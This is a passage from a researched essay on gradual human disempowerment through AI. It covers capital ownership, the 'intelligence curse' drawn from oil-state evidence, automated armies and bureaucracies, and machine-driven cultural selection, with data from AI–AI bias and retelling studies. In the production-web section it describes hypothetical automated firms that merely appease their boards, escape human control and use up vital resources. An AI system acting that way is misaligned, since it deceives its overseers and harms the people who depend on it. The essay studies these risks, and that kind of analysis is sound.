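| 20 | 239 | 164 | 59% |
| 30 | 389 | 662 | 37% |
| 40 | 634 | 2,679 | 19% |

The first group grows sevenfold in 40 years, so people who looked only at their own accounts would see nothing wrong.

Humanity's share of wealth falls only if people don't own all of the second group. If they own all of it through shares and pension funds, they own 100% of assets in every row of the table. If they own four-fifths of it, they still own about 84% of all assets after 40 years. If AI systems own all of it, people own 19% after the same period.

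Davidson would expect owners to move their money into the faster-growing group. But that group may grow faster because nobody in it waits for a human decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that give it up. If they are right, people can keep their share of wealth only by giving up control over how firms use it. After 40 years, they could own everything in the table but closely direct less than a fifth of it.

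### Laine's case that capital entrenches its owners

In *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* (2024), Rudolf Laine argues that people who hold significant capital when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage over everyone else. This is nearly the opposite of Millidge's conclusion about existing owners.

Laine's reason is that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX went far ahead. Talent is scarce, investors struggle to recognise it, and the most talented people often care about things other than pay. With AI, anyone who can afford the compute can run copies of the best researcher. A venture capital fund could launch hundreds of start-ups without finding any founders. People who start with nothing would then lose their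 usual way of overtaking those who start with money.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that if everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return. Someone with a thousand times her neighbour's savings would then still have a thousand times as much a century later, if both reinvested the same proportion.

Laine doesn't expect politics to undo this, and relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes the large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. In Laine's best case, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but hardly anyone without capital can affect the wider world.

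Millidge and Laine disagree mainly about whether newcomers could overtake the existing owners of capital. The industrialists overtook the landowners because they had skills that the landowners' money couldn't buy. If money can buy any skill, people without capital can no longer do what the industrialists did, and existing owners are safer than the aristocracy was. But value may still move to whatever becomes scarce next, such as chips, energy or permission to build, and someone who owned only office blocks might then fall behind much as the landowners did. If the owners of the scarce things are also human, the result is power concentration. It would become gradual disempowerment only with the independent AI systems that Millidge describes.

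### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes how a large part of the economy could stop needing people. In its fictional story, companies adopt software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Firms that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close. The automated firms prefer to deal with one another because those deals go through faster.

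Eventually, robotic manufacturers and firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight can supply one another with everything they need. One firm mines ore, another turns it into robots, and the robots dig the next mine. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a "production web".

At first, goods become cheap, most workers who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and life improves in almost every country. But the firms no longer need people as workers or customers, and so have no commercial reason to protect them. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

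In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells several versions of how automation could disempower people. In one, banks automate to keep up with automated firms, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. In a much faster one, autonomous software organisations earn their own digital currency, and one of them buys controlling shares in major property companies. Critch argues that competition leads to the same result whichever jobs or institutions people automate first.

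The story is least convincing about shareholders. If people own these firms, the profits still belong to them, and an AI chief executive that worked for them would be unlikely to let them run out of food. Critch answers that boards might knowingly give up control. Meetings at which the AI checks its plans with the directors slow the company down, so the board cancels most of them, even though it wishes all boards would agree to slow down. Each company then serves its owners a little less well, though no AI system has disobeyed anyone. This could well happen at some firms, but for it to happen at all of them and continue until food and water ran short, owners would have to keep choosing speed long after the harm was obvious.

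Owners of capital already know much less about their companies than the managers do. Millidge observes that investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses, and that someone with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, and would work in new industries that few investors understood. People might therefore lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

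*Keeping Capital is the Challenge* warns that as convincing falsehoods become easy to produce, people will find it harder to prove ownership or to check that they are receiving everything their ownership entitles them to. AI auditors working for the owners could help if the owners could tell that the auditors were honest.

### Property without wages

Kulveit also replied to Davidson that property rights last only while the state enforces them, although people in the United States or Britain tend to think of them as very stable. Taxes on AI would need the state's cooperation too. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since all property already depends on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, and it applies even if people begin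 by owning every machine in the world.

Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) argues more broadly that economists who write about the world after AGI often assume that some of the numbers change but the basic structure doesn't. Davidson's objection likewise assumes that companies, shares and courts will keep working roughly as they do now, which helps to explain why the two sides don't address each other's arguments. These institutions may keep working that way, but their record comes entirely from societies that needed human workers.

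### Who owns capital now

Humanity owns nearly all the world's capital, but most people own very little of it. The World Inequality Lab estimated in its 2022 report that the richest tenth of people worldwide owned 76% of household wealth and the poorest half 2%. According to the lab's 2018 report, cited by La Vie des idées, the top 1% of earners also captured twice as much income growth between 1980 and 2016 as the bottom half.

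Suppose that labour's share of income fell to zero, everyone earned the same return on their wealth, and no government redistributed anything. The poorest half of humanity would then receive about 2% of the world's income. If output had grown sixtyfold, that 2% would be more than the whole world produces today, so the average person in this group could be far richer than now and still have almost no economic influence. But people who own nothing would receive no income, and much of poorer households' wealth is in their homes, which don't provide them with money to live on.

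Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that if AGI took people's jobs, those with little saved by then would be unable to support themselves. Even if many well-paid jobs remained, a much larger share of income going to capital would tend to increase inequality greatly.

Good investment advice isn't enough, because people also need something to invest and permission to invest it. In the exchange with Davidson, the person answering for Kulveit noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they give AI no advantage. Davidson agreed, and thought the winners would be the people legally allowed to make the best investments.

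Davidson's tax on AI income would help people without capital, but mainly those whose government could collect it. Laine points out that governments would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners, which leaves people in countries without AI companies dependent on gifts. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to the rest of the world, their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. Sixteen doublings would take about 370 years at 3% annual growth, or four years if the economy doubled every three months.

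## Why states serve citizens and what changes when they need them less

Any plan to tax AI and share out the proceeds depends on governments wanting to carry it out. Democratic governments now spend heavily on schools, hospitals and pensions, partly because voters insist. Another explanation is that rulers learned to look after their people because they needed taxes, soldiers, skilled work and everyday obedience, which nobody else could supply. If this explanation is largely right, AI that supplied all four would leave governments with much less reason to care what happens to their citizens.

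### What rulers needed

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states grew more inclusive because they relied on their people for money, labour and military service. Charles I of England governed without a parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to call one because he needed money to fight the Scots, and its members arrived with a long list of grievances. Later, industry needed workers who could read and armies needed willing conscripts, which gave rulers reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think something similar happened in some autocracies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, where the need to invest in education helped bring about democracy after two generations.

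The political scientist Margaret Levi argued that states rely on most people complying voluntarily. A tax office can investigate only a small fraction of taxpayers, so it needs the rest to pay willingly. Margaret Thatcher's government ran into this problem when it introduced the poll tax, a flat-rate local charge, in 1989 and 1990. Millions of people didn't pay, and her successor abolished it.

Being needed does not by itself give people influence over their rulers. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers and gave them no rights. In the Gulf monarchies today, foreigners do most of the work but cannot vote, and governments can deport those who cause trouble. People seem to gain influence when they can withhold what a ruler needs and the ruler can't easily replace them.

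Scholars also dispute the link between taxes and representation. Ross (2001) notes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that many historians trace demands for representation in England and France to monarchs' attempts to raise taxes. But he quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little sign that heavy taxes in the Middle East led to pressure for democracy, though they did cause revolts, especially in the countryside.

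### States that live on oil

A rentier state is the nearest thing to a state that can do without its people. It lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and taxes its citizens' work very little. "Rent" here means income far above what it costs to produce something. The modern idea dates from a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, and a 1987 book edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed it. In Beblawi's definition, as Ross reports it, foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it, while everyone else spends it or hands it out. Oil fits this definition well, but coffee doesn't, because it takes many farmers to grow and the money usually goes to private sellers.

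Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that scholars of the Middle East summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation", reversing an old slogan. Ross sets out several ways it might work. A government with oil money can tax people lightly, so that they ask fewer questions about how it spends. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, stop independent groups from forming, and pay for more soldiers and police. Because oil employs few people, a country can grow rich without the schooling and skilled work that gave people elsewhere the means to organise and bargain.

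### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this theory to AI. Their argument has five premises.

1. Governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can affect who holds power. A government pays for schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a technology company offers free meals because its engineers could leave.
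2. Once AI can do people's work, it will bring in that money without them.
3. Governments and companies that get their money without people will stop investing in people, as many oil states have.
4. The effect will be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human managers, soldiers and officials. AI won't run out, and it could replace all of them.
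5. People without economic value will be unable to force a change, because they'll have no money to spend and no labour to withhold, and a state with AI surveillance and drones could put down a revolt.

Drago and Laine conclude that most people would rely on charity at best. They argue that parents' preference for human teachers wouldn't save teaching jobs, because somebody still has to pay for the schools. They also think any state that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind its rivals.

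The first premise is too narrow. Governments also pay for hospices and the care of people who will never work, and most voters would be appalled if they stopped. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are slow to change, but they argue that incentives shape societies in the long run. Their evidence comes from the historian Ian Morris, who argues that nearly all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and that values changed again when industry needed educated workers and prosperous consumers. This is reasonable evidence that economic needs affect values, but those changes took generations or longer, so we can infer little from them about whether a modern democracy would abandon its citizens within a few decades.

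### The incentive in numbers

A made-up example illustrates the fiscal part of the argument. Suppose schooling a child costs the government 10 and adds 50 to what that child later produces. At a tax rate of 30%, the government collects an extra 15, which more than covers the cost. If AI reduces the added output to 5, the government collects only an extra 1.5, which is less than the schooling cost.

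| | Added output | Extra tax at 30% | Cost of schooling | Net gain to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| AI replaces educated workers | 5 | 1.5 | 10 | −8.5 |
| AI makes educated workers more productive | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

AI could remove the fiscal reason for education without making education worthless. Schooling stops paying for itself once the amount it adds falls below about 33, only a third less than where it started.

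The last row matters because, in some of the economic models described earlier, pay rises even as labour's share of income goes to zero, which would make schooling a better investment than it is now. But if the government also collected 5,000 per citizen from AI companies, losing 20 would make little difference to it. The incentive to invest in people would survive in this case, contrary to what Drago and Laine expect, but it would be too small to give anybody much bargaining power.

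A government with 5,000 per citizen could also easily afford 10 for a school place, so the example shows only that the government would lose one reason to pay. Whether it kept paying would depend on its other reasons, such as elections, fear of unrest and a sense of duty.

### Whether oil weakens democracy

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 by checking whether a country's oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. The analysis accounted for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, its membership of the OECD club of rich countries, and the year. Countries as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than they otherwise would have. The effect was much larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800,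 a new oil industry exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the drop would be only 0.16 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, as the theory predicts.

Ross found some support for the role of taxes. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the effect of taxes faded within two or three years, which suggests that people react to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

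The study had two serious weaknesses. When Ross compared each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. The main result may therefore reflect other differences between countries, such as their colonial history. The study also measured oil exports against GDP, which makes poor countries look more reliant on oil because they produce little else.

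In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published the best-known challenge to the claim that oil and minerals make countries less democratic. They compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency of this kind. They also looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that in 45 of them, resources had done no political harm and might even have helped.

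Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about the period before the 1970s. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and until the 1970s a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and the difference held up under fixed effects. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had tracked whether the 53 oil countries became more democratic without comparing them with countries that had no oil. The oil countries had become somewhat more democratic, but much less so than the rest.

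The best test of the AI argument is what happens when a government loses its oil money and has to rely on its people again. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the group's average. Within 15 years after the peak, the scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to that average, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP over ten years, while pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive. Violent repression stayed about the same for most of the first decade and then fell sharply.

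This is good evidence that money matters, because the change began at the peak and leaving out any single country made little difference to the result. Something else that happened at the same time could have caused the change, though Andersen and colleagues think this is unlikely. Even after their peaks, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

Smith and Waldner doubt that there is a general curse. They argue that nearly all the evidence for one comes from the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that these cases are misleading because oil affected which small monarchies became independent. For example, larger neighbours might absorb seven of ten tiny sheikhdoms, leaving only the three with oil as separate countries. A researcher would then find that every small oil state was a monarchy, even if oil had done nothing to keep the monarchs in power.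 Their article *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* corrects for this and finds that oil has a negligible effect on how long autocracies last.

Evidence from other regions supports their doubts. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while producing a lot of oil, and oil arguably helped to pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without. Guyana has recently discovered enormous amounts of oil, but Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that its politics has not changed in the ways the theory predicts.

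But Smith and Waldner's explanation doesn't easily account for the 36 countries whose production declined, since at most seven of them can be on the Arabian Peninsula. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, find no consensus that a curse exists, but substantial evidence that having a lot of oil helps authoritarian governments survive. The safest reading is probably that oil money helps some autocrats stay in power but rarely brings down an established democracy.

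### Who would collect the money from AI

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil harmed democracy only after governments got hold of the profits. Income from AI would go to companies first, much as oil income did before the 1970s, and many governments might struggle to collect a share.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models this problem for the United Kingdom. Firms pay licence fees for AI and deduct them from their taxable profits, while competition drives their remaining profits towards zero. Ordinary corporate tax therefore collects almost nothing from the surplus AI creates, and a tax on robots doesn't capture it either. To tax this surplus, the government would need a levy on AI revenue or a tax on the fees as they leave the country.

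*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) reaches a similar result for countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income towards capital. When European governments automate their own services, they save on staff but lose more in tax, so public finances get worse in all but two EU member states. If foreigners own the new machines, even more income escapes taxation.

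Unlike rich oil states, such governments would be short of money and might still need whatever they could collect from ordinary people's spending and property. Drago and Laine expect them to rely more and more on corporate taxes, which provided only 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. But the theory that explains why Charles I had to call a parliament also implies that whoever pays the taxes gains the power to bargain. If five AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, ministers would have to listen to those companies' boards. Citizens would lose influence, but as long as people ran the companies, the result would be power concentration, not gradual disempowerment.

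### Norway, Botswana and the Gulf monarchies

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. Its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the finance ministry, on why other countries may find this hard to copy. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had capable officials, little corruption and a press that watched the government closely.

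A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Intelligence Curse* fairly objected that Norway differs from a country like the Democratic Republic of the Congo in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which is better evidence because it covers many countries. It found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. But Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, so its example shows that a democracy can handle a windfall while it still relies on its workers, which is easier than doing so once it no longer does.

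Botswana was much poorer than Norway when it found diamonds. In the mid-1990s its mineral exports were worth 35% of its GDP, the highest figure in Ross's data. By Ross's estimates, that should have lowered its democracy score by about 1.6 points. Yet Botswana has held regular multi-party elections since independence in 1966, and when the ruling party finally lost one in 2024, it gave up power peacefully. This suggests that a country can resist the resource curse without being rich, but one case can't show how often others would.

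The difference between welfare and political power is clearer in the Gulf monarchies. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Each country had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, public services expanded quickly, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

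Like Equatorial Guinea's president, Oman's sultan didn't need his subjects' taxes, but he still built a generous welfare state. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers do this when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's government was fighting an armed rebellion when Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970. Similar threats help to explain generous welfare in most of the other Gulf monarchies. Their citizens have free or cheap services but little say in government, which is close to relative disempowerment.

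So people can still live well under a government that doesn't need their taxes, which counts against the bleakest version of the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives benefits out of fear can withdraw them once the fear is gone, and that AI could detect almost any serious threat before it grew. Their reply depends on whether AI can replace soldiers and police as well as taxpayers.

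### Soldiers who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human soldiers and police restrain a government. If it mistreats them, or the part of the population they come from, they could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse particular orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd.

The fall of the Shah of Iran shows why money alone can't remove this restraint. He spent much of Iran's oil revenue on the military, and Smith and Waldner quote the sociologist Theda Skocpol's observation that he did not rule in alliance with "any independent social class". In February 1979, after months of mass protests and strikes, the army declared itself neutral and stopped fighting for him, and his government collapsed.

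Soldiers who refuse orders don't always prevent a crackdown. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square, but the government found other officers who would. Still, a ruler can't be sure in advance how many soldiers will obey, which is a reason not to give the order.

Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance could remove much of the uncertainty. A regime that needs 100,000 soldiers and police to stay in power has to keep most of them and their families reasonably content. If it needed only 500 engineers to run automated forces, it could pay each of them a fortune and watch them all closely. This is the biggest difference between AI and oil, since oil revenue can fund soldiers' wages but can't replace the soldiers. AI could also identify the organisers of a protest before it began.

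A ruler might still hesitate to depend on machines. The 500 engineers could sabotage or seize the system, and a foreign supplier might be able to switch it off. Developers could also build military AI that refuses unlawful orders. But whether it refused would depend on the people who built and controlled it, while a conscript may refuse for his own reasons, such as having a sister in the crowd.

### Officials and courts

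Rulers also need people to carry out ordinary decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials and judges use some discretion even when applying strict rules. A benefits officer may accept a form that arrives a day late because the claimant was in hospital, and a jury may acquit a defendant it thinks the law treats unfairly. Officials can also delay an order, leak it to a newspaper or resign in protest. A government that wants to do something outrageous needs many willing helpers, any of whom could make it public.

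Governments have good reasons to automate this work. AI systems could handle cases faster and more consistently, and wouldn't take bribes. They also wouldn't build up their own following or defy a minister on grounds of conscience, which some governments would value most.

Human discretion has done much harm too. Officials have used it to favour friends and to deny minorities what the law promised them, and people who face such discrimination might well prefer a machine that applied the same rule to everyone. Automation could make government fairer in ordinary cases. Citizens would lose out mainly in the rare cases where the rule itself is bad or the people at the top are breaking it. Those cases matter most to the argument because that is when officials protect citizens from the government.

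### Votes without work

The best objection to this argument is that people don't need to work to vote. Pensioners do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians court them. The British state pension normally rises each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. Governments of different parties have kept this expensive promise, largely because older people vote in large numbers. If AI put most people out of work, they would form a large majority of voters, and any party that offered them a bigger share of the income from AI ought to win easily.

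This objection is strong wherever elections still decide who governs. Voters there might keep schools open long after the schools had stopped paying for themselves. They might also vote for a basic income, which could make them more dependent on the state, but they would at least have chosen it and could vote to change it.

The usual reply is that a vote takes effect only if people count the ballots, judges uphold the result and soldiers obey the winner. In the Gambia, Yahya Jammeh lost the presidential election of December 2016, conceded, and then rejected the result. He left in January, after neighbouring countries had sent in troops and his own army had declined to fight them. With an automated army that answered only to him, he might have held out for much longer. British pensioners have never faced this risk, because working people still run the society they retire into.

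Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a government that took away people's rights today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny, and that each of these risks would shrink as the government needed people less. Even when these risks are high, people in office nearly always have a motive to take away rights, because elections can remove them.

The reply doesn't show that votes would stop working when jobs disappeared. Established democracies have mostly survived oil wealth, which took away part of their need for taxpayers but left them with human soldiers and officials. The order of automation therefore matters. If companies automate offices and factories first, unemployed voters will still have human judges and soldiers to enforce election results, many of whom will have unemployed relatives. Voters could use that time to decide who may control automated forces and how to share the income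 from AI. If a government automates its army, police and civil service first, voters may have much less power to insist on either decision.

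## What culture is selected for when machines make and spread it

Even if voters keep their power, what they use it for depends partly on their culture. Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They worry that once AI systems make and distribute much of it, ideas may spread without doing people any good.

The argument draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson helped found in the 1980s. A cultural variant is an idea, practice, value or work that people can copy, such as a recipe, a prayer or a way of settling disputes. People copy some variants more than others, so some become common and others disappear. This resembles natural selection, except that people can pass a variant to anyone, not only to their children, and can change it on purpose.

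Some cultural variants spread because they help the people who adopt them. If a village finds a better way to store grain, fewer of its people starve and its neighbours copy the method. Others spread by exploiting the people who adopt them. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain does nothing for its readers, but enough of them send it on to keep it circulating.

The harm a cultural variant could do was limited, because it needed living people to carry it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have sex, had several thousand members in 19th-century America and now have only a handful. Communities with ruinous customs also tended to lose out to neighbours without them. But foot-binding crippled Chinese women for centuries, because a practice can do a great deal of damage and still leave enough people to pass it on.

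### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues that this limit was weakening long before AI. Selection removes bad customs only if there are many separate cultures, the ones with bad customs suffer for them, and customs change slowly enough for the consequences to take effect. A few centuries ago the world had thousands of small peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease could destroy a badly run one. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of them into a few huge cultures that rarely fail and whose values change quickly. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, because values keep changing and little removes the harmful changes.

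Hanson's main example is falling fertility. In nearly all rich countries, birth rates are now too low to keep the population steady without immigration. But contraception and expensive housing may explain much of the fall, and many people are glad to have smaller families. In this theory, a culture is well adapted if it tends to last, whether or not it is good for the people in it.

If Hanson is right, less protection is left than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. AI would therefore remove less of it, and people would begin the change with weaker defences.

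### What AI adds

Earlier inventions such as the printing press changed how far cultural variants could travel, but people still had to create them, choose among them and pass them on. AI can do all of this. One language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) might write an advertisement, another recommend it to a shopper, and a third train on the text of both. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to favour variants that AI systems can easily process and reproduce. Writers and filmmakers may start catering to AI systems, much as video makers now cater to recommendation algorithms.

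People have good reasons to accept culture that machines make and spread. Some people already rely on AI companions, which offer more patience and affection than most of us can get from one another. AI-made songs and stories are cheap, and their makers can tailor them to one person. Once enough conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids AI misses part of what everybody else is talking about.

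Speed is a separate danger. Websites already test two versions of a headline and keep the one that more people click. AI systems could test thousands, and might find conspiracy theories or forms of flattery that work better than any person has come up with. People took years to learn to recognise spam and online propaganda, and Kulveit and colleagues call such learned defences cultural "antibodies". New threats might arrive faster than people could develop defences against them, even if every AI system were only trying to give audiences what they liked.

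### A small model of selection

An invented example shows how culture could turn away from what people like without any change in their tastes. Let m be the share of choosing and passing on that machines do. The fitness of a variant, meaning how fast it spreads, is

fitness = (1 − m) × appeal to people + m × ease of spread by machines

Variant A might be a rambling family story, which scores 1.2 with people and 0.9 with machines. Variant B might be a tidy list of tips, which scores 0.8 with people and 1.4 with machines.

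| Share done by machines (m) | Fitness of A | Fitness of B | Spreads faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.95 | A |
| 0.44 | 1.07 | 1.07 | About equal |
| 0.60 | 1.02 | 1.16 | B |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | B |

A wins until m passes about 0.44. Then B wins, although people still like it less.

When m is 0.6, B gains about 14% on A in each round of copying. If B began as one copy in every hundred, it would make up half of all copies after about 36 rounds. That would take 36 years at one round a year, but about five weeks at one round a day.

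In the model, the old limit on harm could also disappear. Suppose B is so harmful that its appeal to people falls to zero and no person passes it on. It would die out without machines, but it would still beat A once m passed about 0.71.

This assumes that what machines spread has nothing to do with what people like, though companies have good reason to build systems that please their customers. If half of each machine score came from the variant's appeal to people, B wouldn't overtake A until m reached about 0.89. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much machines' choices differ from people's.

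### Which texts language models choose

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Kulveit, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and others by language models. The researchers showed five models a person's description and a model's description of the same item, presented as two different items, and asked them to recommend one. They showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. They also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what.

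| Model that wrote the description | Item | How often people chose it | How often models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

For products, models mostly preferred the model-written descriptions, but people mostly preferred the human-written ones. If the models had simply written better descriptions, people should have chosen them about as often as the models did. The comparison with people is weak because it rests on only 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of item. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

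Laurito and colleagues think this bias could lead to a "gate tax", where people have to pay for AI writing help so that other people's AI assistants don't pass them over. If AI agents later did much of the buying and selling, the same bias might push human sellers out of the market.

It also matters whether each model favours its own writing or all of them favour the same kind. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to find out. Models chose their own text only about two percentage points more often than their general habits predicted, which could easily be chance. An effect of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

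A taste shared across models is more worrying for cultural selection than each model favouring its own style. Separate biases would partly cancel out if many models were in use, but a shared taste pushes culture the same way whichever model people use. The percentages may overstate this push, because the models' choices were erratic. In a typical run where the data recorded the order in which options were presented, that order alone decided about 40% of the items.

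### What changes when models retell a text

Models also alter what they pass on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues gave 20 human-written texts to chains of language models, in which each model rewrote the previous one's output, for 50 rounds. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. Texts that started out very different on these measures often became similar, converging on what the theory of cultural evolution calls an attractor. This effect was stronger when the instructions left models more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. The first rewrite often predicted the end result poorly, so a company that checked only single answers could miss the effect.

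In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash retell texts in chains of 100 retellings, and repeated each chain 100 times. One text was a 195-word news story about library repairs that contained 26 details. On average, 8.8 details survived and the story shrank to about 50 words. The name of the city always survived, but quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared, many within the first few retellings.

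They found a similar narrowing in other texts:

- Ten texts about artificial sweeteners made the same factual points with very different degrees of confidence, from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. All ten ended near 4.4.
- An essay on data privacy set out three points of view. On average 0.9 of them survived, and only 59% of the final versions still said that the choice involved trade-offs.
- When four political arguments appeared in the same text, the ones that people find persuasive survived better than the weaker ones. Which side an argument supported made little difference.
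- Angry posts about changing jobs stayed angry in 94% of chains, but disgust survived in only 4%. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader, the share of angry posts that were still angry fell to 59%, and many of the rest became hopeful.

People who read the retold versions found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. Readers might therefore trust a text more after retelling has removed most of its evidence.

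Some of the loss is unsurprising, since the researchers told each model to share "the important parts", and people also simplify stories when they retell them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that the opposite instruction, to relay a message "as accurately as possible", may make models look better at preserving it than they normally are. Asking for the important parts doesn't as easily explain why cautious texts became bolder and bold ones more cautious. These results also come from one model and a few short texts, and few real messages pass through 100 models without a person stepping in.

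A writing experiment suggests that one person can make a difference, depending on the stage at which they step in. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided short-story writing into planning, drafting, reviewing and revising, and gave each stage to a different person or AI agent. In total, 333 people helped produce 427 stories. Independent readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories were more alike. People were more likely to cut or transform what they received, whereas AI agents tended to keep it and add detail.

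When a person made the plan and AI did everything else, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied. When a person did the revising, the stories were also more varied, but less creative. A person who drafted or reviewed added much less variety. This is encouraging for human influence over culture, but it also means that people could do a lot of work on a story and have little effect on it.

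### What people pick up from models

People copy models as well. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked in podcasts for words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They later extended the study to April 2026, and it now covers 824,634 episodes of mostly unscripted conversation. Speech is a better test than writing because a writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them.

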